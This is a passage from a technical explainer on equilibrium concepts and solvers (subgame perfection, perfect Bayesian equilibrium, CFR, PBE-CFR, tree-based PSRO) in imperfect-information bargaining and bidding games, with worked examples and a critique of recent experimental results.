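After discounting, player 1 gets 6.93 and player 2 gets 5.94. In round 2, player 1 could have had 5.94 by accepting the two hats or 5.88 by walking away. Before discounting, the shares add up to 13, more than 10, because the players value the items differently. Player 2's proposal would have brought the total to 14. At the end, player 2 knows that player 1's option was worth more than 5, but not that it was worth exactly 6. Player 1 has learned nothing for certain about player 2's option.

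### Four starting positions

It is easier to see how revealing a signal changes the tree if the signals are the only hidden facts. One of the five pools in the experiments consists of five identical items, so each must be worth 2 to both players, and the players are dividing 10 in steps of 2. If the rules were changed so that outside options could be worth only 2 or 6, as in the running example, the signal would also identify the option exactly.

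Chance then creates four starting positions, HH, HL, LH and LL, with player 1's signal written first. Player 1 sees only its own signal, so it has two information sets, {HH, HL} and {LH, LL}. After a given offer, if player 1 reveals its signal, player 2 knows both signals and has four singleton information sets. If player 1 conceals its signal, player 2 has two information sets, {HH, LH} and {HL, LL}.

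| Who has revealed | Player 1's information sets | Player 2's information sets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 sets of two positions | 2 sets of two positions |
| Player 1 only | 2 sets of two positions | 4 singletons |
| Player 2 only | 4 singletons | 2 sets of two positions |
| Both | 4 singletons | 4 singletons |

Revealing a signal removes the other player's uncertainty but not the revealer's own. When only player 1 has revealed its signal, only player 1 is still uncertain about its opponent.

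The same counting works for later turns. Fix the offers and vary only the signals and the choices to reveal or conceal. The number of positions doubles at each turn, because each proposal comes with this choice even if the player has already revealed:

| Turn | Positions | Singletons | Sets of two positions | Positions where both have revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, player 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
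| Round 1, player 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Round 2, player 1 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Round 2, player 2 | 32 | 24 | 4 | 12 |
| Round 3, player 1 | 64 | 48 | 8 | 36 |
| Round 5, player 2 | 2,048 | 1,984 | 32 | 1,860 |

By the last turn, 97 per cent of the positions are singletons, because player 1 has had five chances to reveal and revealing once is enough. But these figures count every position in the tree, including those the players never reach. If both players always conceal, play passes only through sets of two positions.

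### When subgames open

A singleton information set does not always start a subgame, because the part of the tree that follows may include some nodes of a later information set but not others. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives an example, and the same thing happens in Bargain when only one side has revealed.

Suppose player 1 has revealed a high signal and player 2, whose signal is low, is about to move. Player 2 knows it is at HL, so its information set is a singleton. If player 2 makes an offer and conceals its signal, player 1's next information set contains two positions, one that follows from HL and one that follows from HH. The part of the tree that starts at player 2's position contains only the first, so it splits player 1's information set and is not a subgame.

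Once both have revealed, no later set contains more than one position, and a subgame starts wherever a player has to move. The earliest such place is player 1's turn in round 2. Player 1 also makes the last offer that anyone can accept, because player 2's turn in round 5 is the final move. Waiting for that last offer costs only 1 per cent a round, which gives player 1 nearly all the power of the proposer in the one-offer game. Working backwards from the end gives these results for the subgames that start in round 2, unless player 2 has already offered player 1 something better:

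| Player 1's option | Player 2's option | Outcome | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 6 | 2 | Deal, 8 to 2 | 7.92 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 6 | Deal, 4 to 6 | 3.96 | 5.94 |
| 6 | 6 | Player 1 walks away | 5.88 | 5.88 |

Strong players may never enter these subgames, even though they fill most of the tree, because a strong player 2 has little reason to open them. If player 1's first offer is poor, player 2 can walk away at once and get 6 × 0.99 = 5.94. If player 2 reveals its signal instead, it gets the same 5.94 from a deal one round later when player 1 is weak, and only 5.88 when player 1 is also strong.

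Both players must normally reveal their signals before a subgame can start, but the last turn is an exception. If player 1 has revealed, player 2's final move starts a subgame even if player 2 has concealed its signal, because no information set comes after that move. Suppose that player 2 is weak and plans to refuse an offer of 4 in round 5, although it would get 3.84 by accepting and 1.90 by refusing. If player 1 has revealed, subgame perfection rules out this plan. If player 1 has concealed, player 2's information set contains two positions, so no subgame starts there and subgame perfection allows the empty threat. As in the entry game with the hidden plant size, perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out the threat in both cases, because accepting is better at both positions.

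### Persistence in the tree and in beliefs

A signal stays hidden in the game tree as long as its owner withholds it, and the other player's information set still contains both positions. That player's uncertainty can disappear much earlier, though, because they can infer the signal from its owner's silence.

Suppose that player 1 is strong with probability 0.4, that weak types always conceal in round 1, and that player 2 has just seen player 1 conceal:

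| What strong types do in round 1 | Positions in player 2's set | Probability that player 1 is strong |
|---|---|---|
| All conceal | 2 | 40% |
| Half reveal | 2 | 25% |
| All reveal | 2 | 0% |

In the bottom row, silence proves weakness, as in the unravelling argument. Player 2 is certain of player 1's type and bargains accordingly. But the set still has two positions, and the rule about subgames depends only on the positions, so no subgame starts there. An analyst who relies on subgames gets no help from player 2's certainty. (The reverse cannot happen. Once a signal is out, the set is a singleton, and any belief about the signal must be correct.)

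Player 2 can also be wrong when its certainty rests on player 1's silence. If a strong player 1 conceals in round 1, contrary to its equilibrium strategy, player 2 concludes that player 1 is weak. If player 1 then reveals a high signal in round 2, player 2 has to become certain that player 1 is strong. Some models rule out such reversals with a support restriction, under which a type given probability zero keeps that probability for the rest of the game. In Bargain, this restriction would require player 2 to disbelieve a signal that cannot be false.

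The rule is harder to judge if player 1 reveals nothing but acts like a strong type, for instance by refusing a deal that any weak type would accept. In *Switching Away From Probability One Beliefs*, Nöldeke and van Damme examined it in a class of repeated signalling games, where an informed party acts repeatedly and others draw inferences each time. They call the restriction dubious in principle and find that it generally makes different types behave alike more than they should. They conclude that theorists should not dismiss equilibria that break the rule, because these may reflect the value of building a reputation. A strong player 1 that missed its chance to reveal can still persuade player 2 by its behaviour if player 2 may abandon a belief it held with certainty, but not under a support restriction.

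### What the simplified game leaves out

Konicki and colleagues wrote in 2026 that hidden information in their empirical games, which are smaller models estimated from simulated play, lasts only while somebody conceals a signal. Large parts of these models therefore consisted mainly of singleton information sets, they wrote. They offered the remark about hidden information as a possible explanation for one of their experimental results.

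An empirical game of Bargain begins with the two draws of high or low. After that, a branch of the tree does not stand for a particular offer. It stands for a policy, which is a trained neural network that chooses the offers, together with the decision to reveal or conceal. The simulator still draws valuations and bundles and uses them to calculate payoffs, but the tree contains only the average payoff at the end of each path. The networks themselves also work with less information than the rules give a player:

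| Fact | Full rules | What a player's network receives | Empirical game tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's own valuation | Known to the player | Included | Left out |
| Exact value of its own option | Known to the player | Only high or low | Only high or low |
| The other player's valuation | Never revealed | Left out | Left out |
| Proposed divisions | Both see them | Included | Replaced by the policy's label |
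| The other player's signal, once revealed | Known | Included | Included |

The second row affects how the network can play. A player with a high signal and an offer of 8 should accept if its outside option is worth 6 and walk away if it is worth 10. The network receives the same input in both cases, so it must treat them alike.

In the empirical tree, only the two signals remain hidden, and the table of information sets above applies almost unchanged. Uncertainty can end even sooner there because Konicki and colleagues add new policies at only a few information sets in each step of their method. In their illustration, player 2 gains a new policy only where its signal is high and player 1 has concealed its own. The player to move next can see the label of the policy that the other has just used. If player 2 used the new policy, player 1 would therefore know that player 2's signal was high,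 even if player 2 had not revealed it. Under the full rules, player 1 would see only an offer, which a player 2 with a low signal could also have made.

In the full game, by contrast, players are still far from certain after both signals are revealed. In the example with the book, hats and balls, 21 valuations give the pool a total value of 10, and player 2 initially considers all of them equally likely for player 1. Player 1's signal doesn't narrow them down, because chance draws it independently of the valuation. After player 1 reveals "high", player 2's information set still contains positions for all 21 valuations and, for most of them, several possible values of the outside option.

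Offers provide evidence about valuations. Player 1 asked for both hats twice, which suggests that it likes hats. But a player who did not care about hats could have made the same proposals, so every position stays in the set and only the probabilities change. No proposal can reduce the set to one position, and the rules provide no way to prove a valuation or the exact value of an option. The uncertainty therefore remains in the tree until the talks end, even if the players become more confident in their beliefs.

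The full game therefore has no subgame apart from itself, not even at player 2's final move, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect, including those that rely on empty threats. Subgame perfection does rule out some equilibria in the empirical games, but only because the model omits the valuations and the exact options.

The experiments may have hidden less information than the game's rules do. Konicki and colleagues used five settings of the game, and they list the pair of valuations among the things they drew for each setting. If a pair stayed the same throughout a setting, a network trained on many plays could learn what the other side wanted, and only the outside options would be truly hidden.

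### A game that hides something in every round

Konicki and colleagues also used GenGoof, an abstract relative of the card game Goofspiel, in which players bid for point cards with cards of their own. Their experiments use a three-round version. In each round, both players see an outcome drawn at random, without replacement, from an initial set of four. Player 1 then chooses one of four actions, and player 2 chooses one of four without seeing player 1's choice. Both choices become public before the next round. The outcome and the two actions determine a reward of 0 to 10 for each player, and the rewards add up over the game.

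| Round | Player 1's information sets | Positions in each | Player 2's information sets | Positions in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 192 | 1 | 192 | 4 |
| 3 | 6,144 | 1 | 6,144 | 4 |

Half of all information sets contain four positions, in the last round as in the first. Players cannot choose to reveal anything early or keep it secret for longer than one move. Only the decision player 1 has just made is hidden from player 2, so player 2's belief depends only on how it expects player 1 to play. In Bargain, chance determines the hidden information before the first move, so beliefs also depend on how likely each signal was.

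In GenGoof, every position where player 1 moves starts a subgame, because player 1 knows everything that has happened and the four positions in player 2's next information set all follow from that position. Player 2 has to reply whatever player 1 does, so play within the subgame always reaches that set and Bayes' rule always determines player 2's belief. Any subgame perfect equilibrium of the full GenGoof is therefore optimal at every information set, given beliefs derived from the strategies. The modeller has no off-path beliefs to choose, although far more of the tree consists of information sets with several positions than in the signals-only version of Bargain.

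In 2026 Konicki and colleagues added a variant, PrivateGenGoof, in which player 2 sees player 1's action but neither player sees chance's outcome until the round is over. In round 1, player 1 has a single information set with four positions, one for each outcome, and player 2 has four such sets, one for each action it may have seen. Player 1 doesn't know the outcome when it acts, so its action cannot signal it. The players' information sets are never singletons, so subgames start only at the chance move that opens each round.

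## Computing equilibria when information is hidden for part of the game

If every player always knows its position in the game tree, a computer can solve the game in one pass from the end to the beginning. At each final decision, it picks the mover's best move and replaces the decision with the resulting payoffs, then does the same one step earlier. A pass like this produced the outcomes of Bargain after both signals are out. The number of steps grows only in proportion to the size of the tree. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007) showed that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, such a pass can find one of the most demanding kinds of equilibrium.

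The procedure fails when information is hidden. In the two-round example with late exit, the best second offer is 2 if at most half of those still bargaining are strong, and 6 otherwise. The share who are strong depends on who refused the first offer, and people decide whether to refuse it based on the second offer they expect. The two rounds therefore have to be solved together. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) explains that the same is true of poker, one popular form of which has 10^161 decision points.

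The game is far too big to get around this by listing every strategy of each player in a table. In three-round GenGoof, player 1 has 6,340 information sets with four actions at each, and so has 4^6,340 strategies, a number with more than 3,800 digits. The sequence form instead describes a strategy by the probability of each sequence of the player's own moves, and player 1 has only 25,361 of those. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2026) notes that this description grows linearly with the size of the game tree, while the table grows exponentially.

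Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo (1992) used this idea to solve two-player zero-sum games in time polynomial in the size of the tree. Their algorithm requires perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. They showed that the problem is NP-hard without it. Bernhard von Stengel developed the sequence form further in 1996.

Bargaining is not zero-sum, because both sides can lose when a deal fails, so the guarantee no longer holds. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) recounts that Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player table game is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but the known ways of finding it may involve following an enormously long chain of steps. A fast method for any PPAD-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class, but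 nobody knows one. A table game can be written as a tree in which the second mover can't see the first move, so games in tree form are at least as hard to solve.

This is a worst-case result, and the one-offer game still takes only a few lines of arithmetic to solve. Stricter definitions of equilibrium don't necessarily make the problem harder. According to *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (2026), finding a proper equilibrium, a strong refinement of Nash, is also PPAD-complete for two-player table games. But anyone who computes equilibria of a bargaining game relies on methods that usually work, though they haven't been proven to work every time.

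### How quickly hidden facts come out

Programmers of card games long relied on a shortcut called perfect information Monte Carlo. The program deals the unseen cards at random, consistent with what it has observed, solves the resulting game as if every player could see all the cards, and repeats this many times. It then plays the move with the best average result.

The shortcut makes two kinds of error, which Ian Frank and David Basin described in 1998. The first, strategy fusion, is to assume that a player can act differently in cases it can't tell apart. Suppose the uninformed party in the one-offer game, with q = 0.4, could take 5 for certain instead of making an offer. A program that solves the two cases separately gives the uninformed party 8 from a weak type and 4 from a strong one, or 6.4 on average, so it recommends bargaining. But the uninformed party has to make both types the same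 offer, which earns 4.8, less than the certain 5. The second error, non-locality, is to ignore what the opponent's earlier choices imply. A refusal suggests that the other side is strong, but because the rules also allow a weak type to refuse, the program keeps drawing both types with the same probabilities as before.

Despite these errors, the shortcut produced expert-level bridge and skat programs. Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search*, tried to explain this success by measuring three properties of games. One is the disambiguation factor, which is how quickly a player's information set shrinks between turns. In their artificial games, it is the probability that an information set splits in half before the player's next turn, and each half can split further. At 0, players never learn anything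 directly about the other side's secret, and at 1, every set immediately becomes a singleton.

Long and colleagues generated 10,000 small artificial games for each combination of properties and let the shortcut play against an equilibrium strategy. The shortcut did much better as the factor approached 1. It lost most at middling values rather than low ones, because even random play does fairly well when players have very little information. The researchers then estimated the factor in real games from random play. It was about 0.6 in skat and hearts, where every card played removes possibilities. The artificial games suggest that in games like skat the shortcut would lose only about 0.1 per game to an equilibrium player, with a win counted as 1 and a defeat as −1. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which nothing is revealed until the end, the factor is 0. The second player should win 0.056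 bets a game. The shortcut won that much against an equilibrium player but lost 0.166 to an opponent that exploited its mistakes.

Bargain has no single factor of this kind. In the signals-only version, if both players decide at random whether to reveal, a set of two positions splits with probability 1/2 between a player's turns, which is close to skat. If both always conceal, the sets never shrink, as in poker. Random play is therefore a poor guide to what players will face in equilibrium. In the full game, a revealed signal shrinks the other player's set once, and the valuations stay hidden to the end. The measure fits GenGoof even less well. By its next turn, player 2 has learned the action that was hidden before, but a new one is hidden, so its sets always contain four positions. The factor suits games in which chance deals all the secrets at the start, as in the artificial trees.

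### Solving only the part of the game that matters

Later researchers asked more precisely which positions a program must consider when it works out the rest of a game during play. Poker programs that beat professionals first compute a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and then improve it for the situation at hand. This is called subgame solving, though "subgame" has a looser meaning here, because it can start from a group of positions, with a chance move that selects one of them.

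The usual group contains every position that the players' common knowledge leaves open. In signals-only Bargain, a strong player 1 considers HH and HL possible, but player 2 would also consider LH possible at HH and LL possible at HL. The group therefore contains all four positions before either side reveals its signal, two after one side reveals, and one after both do. In many larger games, these groups are too big to list. In *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021), Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm let the program discard positions that the player to move knows to be impossible, whatever the opponent may still consider possible. A later version of the approach, in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), reached superhuman play in Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board. Other researchers, including Arjonilla,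 Saffidine and Cazenave in *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024), kept the old shortcut but applied it later in the search.

The choice among equilibria can matter even in zero-sum games. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, give an example in which player 2 picks heads or tails and player 1 tries to match the choice without seeing it. Player 1 can also forfeit, which is always a mistake. Suppose player 1's blueprint, the strategy to be improved, forfeits half the time. To make sure that the improved strategy is no worse than the blueprint, a common method adds a move that lets player 2 decline to play on and take what it could have earned against the blueprint. Any player 1 strategy that makes player 2 decline is then an equilibrium strategy in the modified game, and the blueprint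 is one of these. Player 2 cannot decline in the real game, so the forfeits greatly reduce player 1's payoff there.

Such equilibria have the same fault as an empty threat, since a bad move in a part of the tree that play never reaches does not lower the player's payoff. Kubíček and colleagues remove them by requiring good play even where player 2 would not enter. In their experiments this sometimes more than halved what an opponent could gain by exploiting the strategy. Their safety guarantee holds only in zero-sum games.

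### Learning from regret

Both solvers that Konicki and colleagues built for Bargain and GenGoof are based on counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and three colleagues introduced in 2007. The program plays a game against itself over many passes. After each pass it calculates the regret for every move at every information set, which is how much better the player would have done with that move than with its current mix of moves. In the next pass it plays each move with probability proportional to its total regret so far, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, it plays all moves with equal probability.

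CFR can be followed by hand in the one-offer game with q = 0.4. Suppose the uninformed party chooses between offers of 3 and 6, and everybody accepts 6. All other choices start at fifty-fifty. An offer of 3 then earns 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 and an offer of 6 earns 4, so the mixture earns 3.75 and the regrets are −0.25 and +0.25. A weak type offered 3 gets 3 by accepting, 2 by leaving and 2.5 on average, so its regret for accepting is 0.5. CFR multiplies this by the probability that chance and the other player lead to that decision, here 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which gives 0.15. A strong type has a positive regret for leaving.

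| Pass | Chance of an offer of 3 | Weak type accepts 3 | Accumulated regret for offering 3 | Accumulated regret for offering 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 38% | 100% | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 61% | 100% | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 87% | 100% | 0.38 | −0.12 |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 0.38 | −0.32 |

From the second pass on, weak types accept the low offer of 3 and strong types leave, so that offer earns 4.2 and its probability gradually rises. CFR outputs the average strategy over all passes, which makes the low offer with probability 96 per cent after 100 passes. In larger games the strategies from individual passes may cycle forever, and only their average converges.

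In two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, CFR's average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. In other games CFR often gives good results, but they are not guaranteed. CFR also stops improving replies to offers that are no longer made. In passes 2 and 3, for example, the uninformed party never offers 3, so the weight on every reply to that offer is zero. The first pass had already corrected those replies, but in a larger game CFR can stop with a bad reply at a decision that play no longer reaches, and that reply may be the empty threat that keeps play from getting there.

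### One subgame at a time

The solver that Konicki and colleagues published in 2025 removes empty threats wherever the tree has subgames. It follows a plan by Marek Kaminski, who extended the backward pass to games with hidden information in 2019:

1. Find every position that starts a subgame.
2. Arrange these positions in layers, from the innermost subgames to the whole game.
3. Solve the innermost subgames with CFR.
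4. Keep those solutions fixed, and run CFR on the next layer out, but only at information sets that still lack a solution.
5. Repeat until the root.

Kaminski's plan left open how to find the equilibria of subgames that contain hidden information, and testing every combination of strategies would take exponential time. With CFR, the work is proportional to the size of the tree times the number of passes. If a game has no subgame other than itself, the method reduces to ordinary CFR. In the simplified models of Bargain, most subgames begin only after both signals have been given, so CFR has to solve everything before that point together.

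To check the solver, Konicki and colleagues calculated how much players could gain by deviating in each subgame and recorded the largest gain. With ordinary CFR, this gain was often large, and it grew as the models became more complex. With the new solver, it was roughly a thousand times smaller in Bargain and ten times smaller in GenGoof. So ordinary CFR does not happen to find subgame perfect equilibria, at least in these models.

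### Beliefs where play never goes

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium also constrains play at information sets with several positions. A program that looks for one needs a rule for the beliefs that Bayes' rule doesn't determine. Konicki and colleagues took theirs from Giacomo Bonanno's 2011 definition, which ranks all positions in the tree in a plausibility order. A position is as plausible as the one before it if the move between them is made by chance or used by the strategies, and less plausible if the strategies never use that move. In each information set, the player must give positive probability to the most plausible positions and none to the others.

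This forbids some odd beliefs. Suppose that player 2 would always choose d over e at a position that play is not supposed to reach, and that player 3 moves next without seeing the choice. If play does get there, player 3 has to believe that player 2 chose d. But the definition does not rank two types that both make a demand neither was supposed to make. Either type may count as more plausible, or both may count equally. The definition therefore allows the belief that supported the three equilibria in the bluffing example, that anyone who makes an unexpected demand is weak.

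PBE-CFR, the 2026 algorithm, has to choose one belief. It works as follows:

1. Give every move the same probability at its information set, and every position in a set the same belief.
2. Go through the tree and calculate the regret for each move, using the player's beliefs about its position as weights. CFR would use the probability that the others lead play there.
3. Update the strategies from the accumulated regrets, as in CFR.
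4. Build a plausibility order from the new strategies. Where they can lead to an information set, set its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Elsewhere, divide the probability equally among the most plausible positions.
5. After the last pass, average the strategies, giving each pass equal weight, and calculate the beliefs once more.

The change in step 2 removes the blind spot. In each of passes 2 and 3 of the example above, the weak type's accumulated regret for leaving would fall by 1, the full difference in payoffs, even though nobody was offering 3.

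The equal division in step 4 is simple, but it makes the algorithm stricter than the definition it implements. In the bluffing example, strong types make up 40 per cent of informed parties. After an unexpected demand, equal division raises the uninformed party's belief that it faces a strong type to 50 per cent, and it will then accept any demand up to 8.2. An informed party could therefore demand 8.1 and get it. This is more than either type earns in any of the three equilibria, so the algorithm rejects all three.

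Equal division can also discard sound information. In PrivateGenGoof, player 1's action tells player 2 nothing about the outcome that chance drew. Suppose chance picks one of the four outcomes 70 per cent of the time. After an unexpected action by player 1, PBE-CFR lowers the probability that player 2 assigns to that outcome from 70 to 25 per cent, whereas sequential equilibrium would keep it at 70.

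Konicki and colleagues prove that PBE-CFR converges to a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but only for two-player zero-sum games. In these games, the regret at each information set is at most the range of payoffs times the number of moves, divided by the square root of the number of passes. Miltersen and Sørensen had already shown how to find a sequential equilibrium, a stricter concept, for the same class in polynomial time. PBE-CFR matters more for games such as Bargain and GenGoof, where no proof applies and the evidence is experimental.

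They tested accuracy on about 1,200 models of four-outcome PrivateGenGoof and about 800 of the five-outcome version. The measure was the largest gain available from changing one move at one information set, averaged over the models:

| Passes | Four outcomes | Five outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 2,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0097 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

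The errors are about 0.1% of payoffs, which are around 10 in these games, but they barely shrink after the first thousand passes. If they fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of passes, the error in the last row would be about 0.003. A small error seems to remain however long the algorithm runs, which may well happen with a method that has no guarantee of convergence. PBE-CFR was slower than CFR, but its running time was of the same order of magnitude.

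### Growing a model from learned responses

The full game of Bargain is too large for any of these solvers. Konicki and colleagues apply them to an empirical game instead, and they build it with a version of policy space response oracles (PSRO). Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced PSRO in 2017. It starts with a few strategies, solves the small game they form, trains a new strategy that does well against the solution, adds it and repeats. Usually the empirical game is a table. The tree-exploiting version keeps it as a tree, which preserves some of the order of moves and of who knows what. Each round has five steps:

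1. Solve the current tree. The solution is the target.
2. For each player, train a neural network in the simulator of the full game to do as well as possible against the target. In Bargain, a small network with 100 hidden units trains for 150,000 steps.
3. Estimate how much the new policy would gain at each of the player's information sets, counting sets that play often reaches more heavily. Pick M of them at random, favouring those with the largest gains, and add the policy there as a new branch.
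4. Simulate the new combinations of strategies and record the average payoffs at the ends of the new paths.
5. Solve the enlarged tree and measure how far the solution is from equilibrium in the full game.

The limit M keeps the tree manageable, since adding each new policy at every information set would produce 3,000 to 4,000 sets after five rounds. A large M covers more of the game early, but each payoff is then estimated from fewer simulations because the number per round is fixed (100 in Bargain and 200 in GenGoof).

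The solver in step 1 guides the search, because it determines what the networks train against. The solver in step 5 only scores the model, and the score is the solution's regret in the full game, summed over both players. Konicki and colleagues wanted to know whether a refined equilibrium is a better guide than a plain Nash equilibrium from CFR. They suspected that strategies with empty threats are easy to exploit in the full game, so a network trained against them learns little of use.

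### The 2025 results

For Bargain, they generated five settings of the game and let M be 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. They combined two guides, Nash and subgame perfect, with the same two solvers for scoring. Each combination had 25 runs of at most 30 rounds, and a run stopped early once new policies gained no more than 0.1.

Every tree version reached lower regret than the usual table version, even with M = 1. The longest run took 80 hours for the table version and between 3 and 38 hours for the tree versions, depending on the version. Peak memory was 20 gigabytes for the table version and 5 to 12 gigabytes for the tree versions.

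The comparison between guides is less clear. Konicki and colleagues took the area under each regret curve from the fifth round on, so that a smaller area means faster progress. They then shuffled the labels "Nash" and "subgame perfect" among the runs 1,000 times to see how often chance alone would favour subgame perfection by as much as the real data did. That fraction is the p-value:

| M | p-value, Nash scoring | p-value, subgame perfect scoring | Longest run, Nash guide | Longest run, subgame perfect guide |
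|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.862 | 0.286 | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.823 | 12 hours | 16 hours |
| 4 | 0.007 | 0.105 | 11 hours | 3 hours |
| 8 | 0.006 | 0.021 | 19 hours | 6 hours |
| 16 | 0.636 | 0.086 | 31 hours | 30 hours |

The running times are those with Nash scoring. Three of the ten comparisons are significant at the 0.05 level. In four of the other seven, the Nash guide was slightly ahead. If the guides were equally good and the tests independent, three or more significant results out of ten would occur about 1 per cent of the time, so the pattern is probably not pure luck. But no result passes the strict correction for ten tests, which requires a p-value below 0.005.

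For M = 4 with Nash scoring, the reported difference in area is 0.124, the smallest of the six in favour of subgame perfection, yet its p-value is 0.007. With subgame perfect scoring, the difference is 0.787 and the p-value is 0.105. Either the results varied far less under Nash scoring or one of the figures is a misprint. The best support for the subgame perfect guide is that its significant results fall at M = 4 and M = 8, the two values at which the method worked best overall.

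In GenGoof, the subgame perfect guide also did better than the Nash guide when the model left out chance's draws in the last round or the last two. Those simplified models outperformed the complete one, which Konicki and colleagues had not expected. They added single actions to the tree in rounds where the model included the draw, and whole learned policies in the other rounds. With a tight limit on new branches, whole policies seem to have been more useful than extra detail. They reported no significance tests for GenGoof.

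### Did beliefs help?

In 2026, Konicki and colleagues repeated the experiment using PBE-CFR as the guide, with 500 passes per solution and Nash scoring throughout. In Bargain, over 25 runs for each value of M, neither guide was clearly better. The Nash guide was slightly ahead at M = 4 and the perfect Bayesian guide at M = 8. In GenGoof, the perfect Bayesian guide was mostly ahead, but each condition had only five runs. They reported no significance tests for either game.

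They suggest that the difference comes from the information sets. In GenGoof, player 2 never sees player 1's latest action, so the model gains more information sets with several positions as it grows, and beliefs matter in those sets. The information sets in the Bargain models are mostly singletons, where a refined guide is less useful.

This does not fit their own 2025 result. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium in Bonanno's sense is also subgame perfect, so it excludes every empty threat that the subgame solver excludes. If excluding those threats helped in Bargain in 2025, it should have helped again in 2026. A subgame must start at a singleton information set, so subgame perfection can do the most in a tree full of singletons. The shortage of larger sets would explain why beliefs add little to subgame perfection, but not why a guide that includes subgame perfection did no better than Nash.

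The results may conflict because the 2025 advantage was partly luck. It appeared in three of ten comparisons, and one of those was M = 4 with Nash scoring, where the Nash guide did slightly better in 2026.

Another possibility is that PBE-CFR finds poorer solutions in Bargain than the subgame solver does. The subgame solver finishes each subgame before moving outwards, while PBE-CFR adjusts the whole tree at once. Konicki and colleagues checked PBE-CFR's accuracy only on PrivateGenGoof, so nobody knows how close it came to subgame perfection in Bargain.

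The two solvers may also select different equilibria, since bargaining games tend to have many. After an unexpected policy, PBE-CFR treats high and low signals as equally likely, even if high signals are rare. A network trained against this target may learn to bargain with opponents who draw strange conclusions. The problem would be worst early in the negotiation, before both signals are revealed, when the subgame solver imposes no beliefs.

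The gain in GenGoof is also not clear evidence that beliefs help. In the full game, any subgame perfect equilibrium is already optimal given the beliefs that follow from its strategies, and the same holds for any model that keeps the order of moves. The perfect Bayesian guide may therefore have done better in 2026 for the same reason that the subgame perfect guide did better in 2025. Comparing the two guides directly would show whether beliefs add anything, but neither paper does this. PrivateGenGoof would be a better game for the comparison, since its subgames start only at chance's draws and an empty threat by player 2 can survive subgame perfection. Konicki and colleagues used that game to test the accuracy and speed of PBE-CFR, but not to compare guides.
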